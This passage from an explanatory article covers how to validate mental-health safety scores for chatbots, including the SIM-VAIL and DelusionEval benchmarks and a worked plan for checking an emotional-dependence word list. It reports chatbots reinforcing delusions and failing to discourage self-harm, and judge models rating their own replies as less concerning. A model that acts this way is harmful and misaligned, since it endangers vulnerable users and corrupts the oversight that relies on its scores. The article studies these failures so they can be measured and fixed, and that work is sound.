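To validate the scores, the researchers recruited 27 doctors, who gave 491 ratings of 375 exchanges without knowing the judge's scores or which chatbot had replied. On average, the doctors rated the realism of the simulated users' messages 4.14 out of 5. Their safety ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49, while the ratings two doctors gave the same exchange correlated at 0.41.

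The researchers conclude that the judge ranks replies at least as reliably as another clinician would. That is a low bar, because the doctors often disagreed. But the disagreement also means that 0.49 understates how well the judge matches medical opinion as a whole. If the doctors' errors are independent, the judge's expected correlation with the average of a very large panel is:

0.49 ÷ √0.41 ≈ 0.77

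A panel of psychiatrists might agree more closely. Only 11 of the 27 doctors disclosed a specialty, and most of those were in general practice or general medicine.

Rewording the judge's instructions made little difference. The researchers rescored every conversation with two paraphrases of the scoring definitions, and agreement among the three versions was 0.96 (1 would be perfect). This is consistent with Khan and Hadfield-Menell's results, because the paraphrases kept the same definitions and the same judge model, whereas the five benchmarks differed in what they counted as unsafe. The content of the definitions seems to matter more than their wording.

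The choice of judge model mattered more. Four models scored conversations that included their own, and on average they rated their own replies 0.9 points less concerning than the other three judges did. The gap was 1.76 points for Grok 4 and 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. SIM-VAIL's main results avoid this bias because the main judges were not among the nine chatbots. A word list also avoids it, though it can still score a model too favourably if the model happens not to use the listed terms.

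SIM-VAIL also includes an experiment in which the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Later replies were less concerning than in the original conversation for all five turns the researchers followed. This is good evidence that one reply can affect the chatbot's later behaviour, but it doesn't show any effect on patients, since a simulated user can't get better or worse.

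The results also may not apply to the apps people use. SIM-VAIL accessed the chatbots through the developer interface, without the memory and extra instructions of the consumer versions. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with two versions of ChatGPT and found large differences between the developer interface and the ordinary chat window.

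### DelusionEval's real conversations

*DelusionEval* replaces the simulated users with real ones. It uses 589 excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, from the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm. The tested model receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. A model judge then checks that reply for one of 16 behaviours. The reply never becomes part of the later conversation, so every model is tested on the same situations.

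This design can show what a score misses by covering only a short stretch of text. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0 per cent of replies. Adding another 350 earlier messages from the real conversation raised the rate to 41.1 per cent, so a developer who tested only short conversations would have underestimated it.

A list of harmful phrases can't detect danger that comes from what a chatbot leaves out. Evaluators could count protective phrases, such as the name of a helpline, and treat their absence as a warning, but they would still need another way to recognise the conversations that call for such phrases.

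In Moore and colleagues' test, GPT-4o showed delusion-related behaviours in 50.3 per cent of its new replies, compared with 86.2 per cent of the original replies, although GPT-4o had written most of the originals. They caution that some fall was inevitable because they had picked excerpts where the behaviour was already present, and that the original chatbots may have had memories and instructions that the test lacked.

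The judge agreed only moderately with human readers on these 16 behaviours (kappa 0.509), and a Gemini model did slightly better (0.562). Even so, a developer with permission to use the data could run a word list on the same replies to see which behaviours it detects. A person should then read the replies on which the list and the judge disagree, since either could be wrong.

### A validation plan for a dependence score

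Suppose the developer of a companion app with 100,000 weekly users has written a word list for emotional dependence and counts how often phrases such as "you're all I have" appear in users' messages.

The developer first writes down that the score will be used to show people with high scores a short message suggesting other sources of company and support. The developer will test whether these people are much more likely than others to be dependent, as trained readers define it. The developer won't use the score to diagnose anyone or to advertise the app as safe.

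At a provisional threshold of 0.5, the score flags 5,000 users. With users' consent, two readers who can't see the scores label a random sample of 500 flagged users and 2,000 unflagged ones. They find dependence in 200 of the flagged users (40 per cent) and 40 of the unflagged (2 per cent). These rates imply 2,000 correct flags and 1,900 missed cases among the other 95,000 users, so recall is about 51 per cent. If the readers had labelled only flagged users, the developer would not know that the score misses almost half of the dependent users. The estimate is still rough, because chance variation in the unflagged sample alone could put recall between about 44 and 59 per cent.

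The developer then looks at the errors for each category of words. For simplicity, each flag here comes from one category.

| Category | Correct flags / flags labelled | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity ("you're all I have") | 160 / 250 | 64% |
| Separation ("I hate logging off") | 35 / 100 | 35% |
| Routine ("first thing every morning") | 5 / 150 | 3% |

The rate among users flagged by the routine phrases is barely above the 2 per cent rate among unflagged users. Deleting these phrases removes about 1,500 flags, only 50 of them correct, which raises precision to 56 per cent and leaves recall at 50 per cent. Because the developer chose the deletion after seeing the results, the developer needs to confirm these figures on a new sample.

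The app runs on two models, and the original list performs very differently for their users:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Flagged | 5% | 5% |
| Precision | 50% | 25% |
| Recall | 72% | 27% |
| Estimated share dependent | 3.5% | 4.6% |

The equal flag rates had made the two groups look alike. Perhaps the newer model attracts younger users who express attachment in different words. Until the developer finds and tests those words, the score is unsuitable for comparing the models, and the newer model's users will often not receive the message.

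To check how much the weights matter, the developer ranks users under several reasonable sets of weights and flags the top 3,500 each time. If the lists are nearly the same, the choice of weights hardly matters. If they differ a lot, the readers should label a sample of the users flagged by only one set, because those labels can show which set works better.

The threshold depends on what the message does. The developer decides that failing to show it to a dependent user is four times as bad as showing it to someone who doesn't need it. The message is then worth showing when the probability of dependence is above 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.2. The readers label 400 more users with scores between 0.3 and 0.5 and find dependence in 100 of them, or 25 per cent. Below 0.3, about 1 per cent are dependent. The developer should therefore lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3. If 3,000 users score between 0.3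 and 0.5, this raises recall from 50 to 69 per cent and lowers precision from 56 to 42 per cent.

So far, the developer has only compared the score with readers' opinions. To find out whether it predicts anything that matters to users, the developer asks random samples of high and low scorers about loneliness, sleep and time with other people, and asks again after three and six months. The developer then compares high and low scorers who spend similar amounts of time on the app and gave similar answers at the start. If high scorers do no worse, the developer should stop calling the score a measure of risk. To test separately whether the message helps high scorers, the developer could show it to a random half of them.
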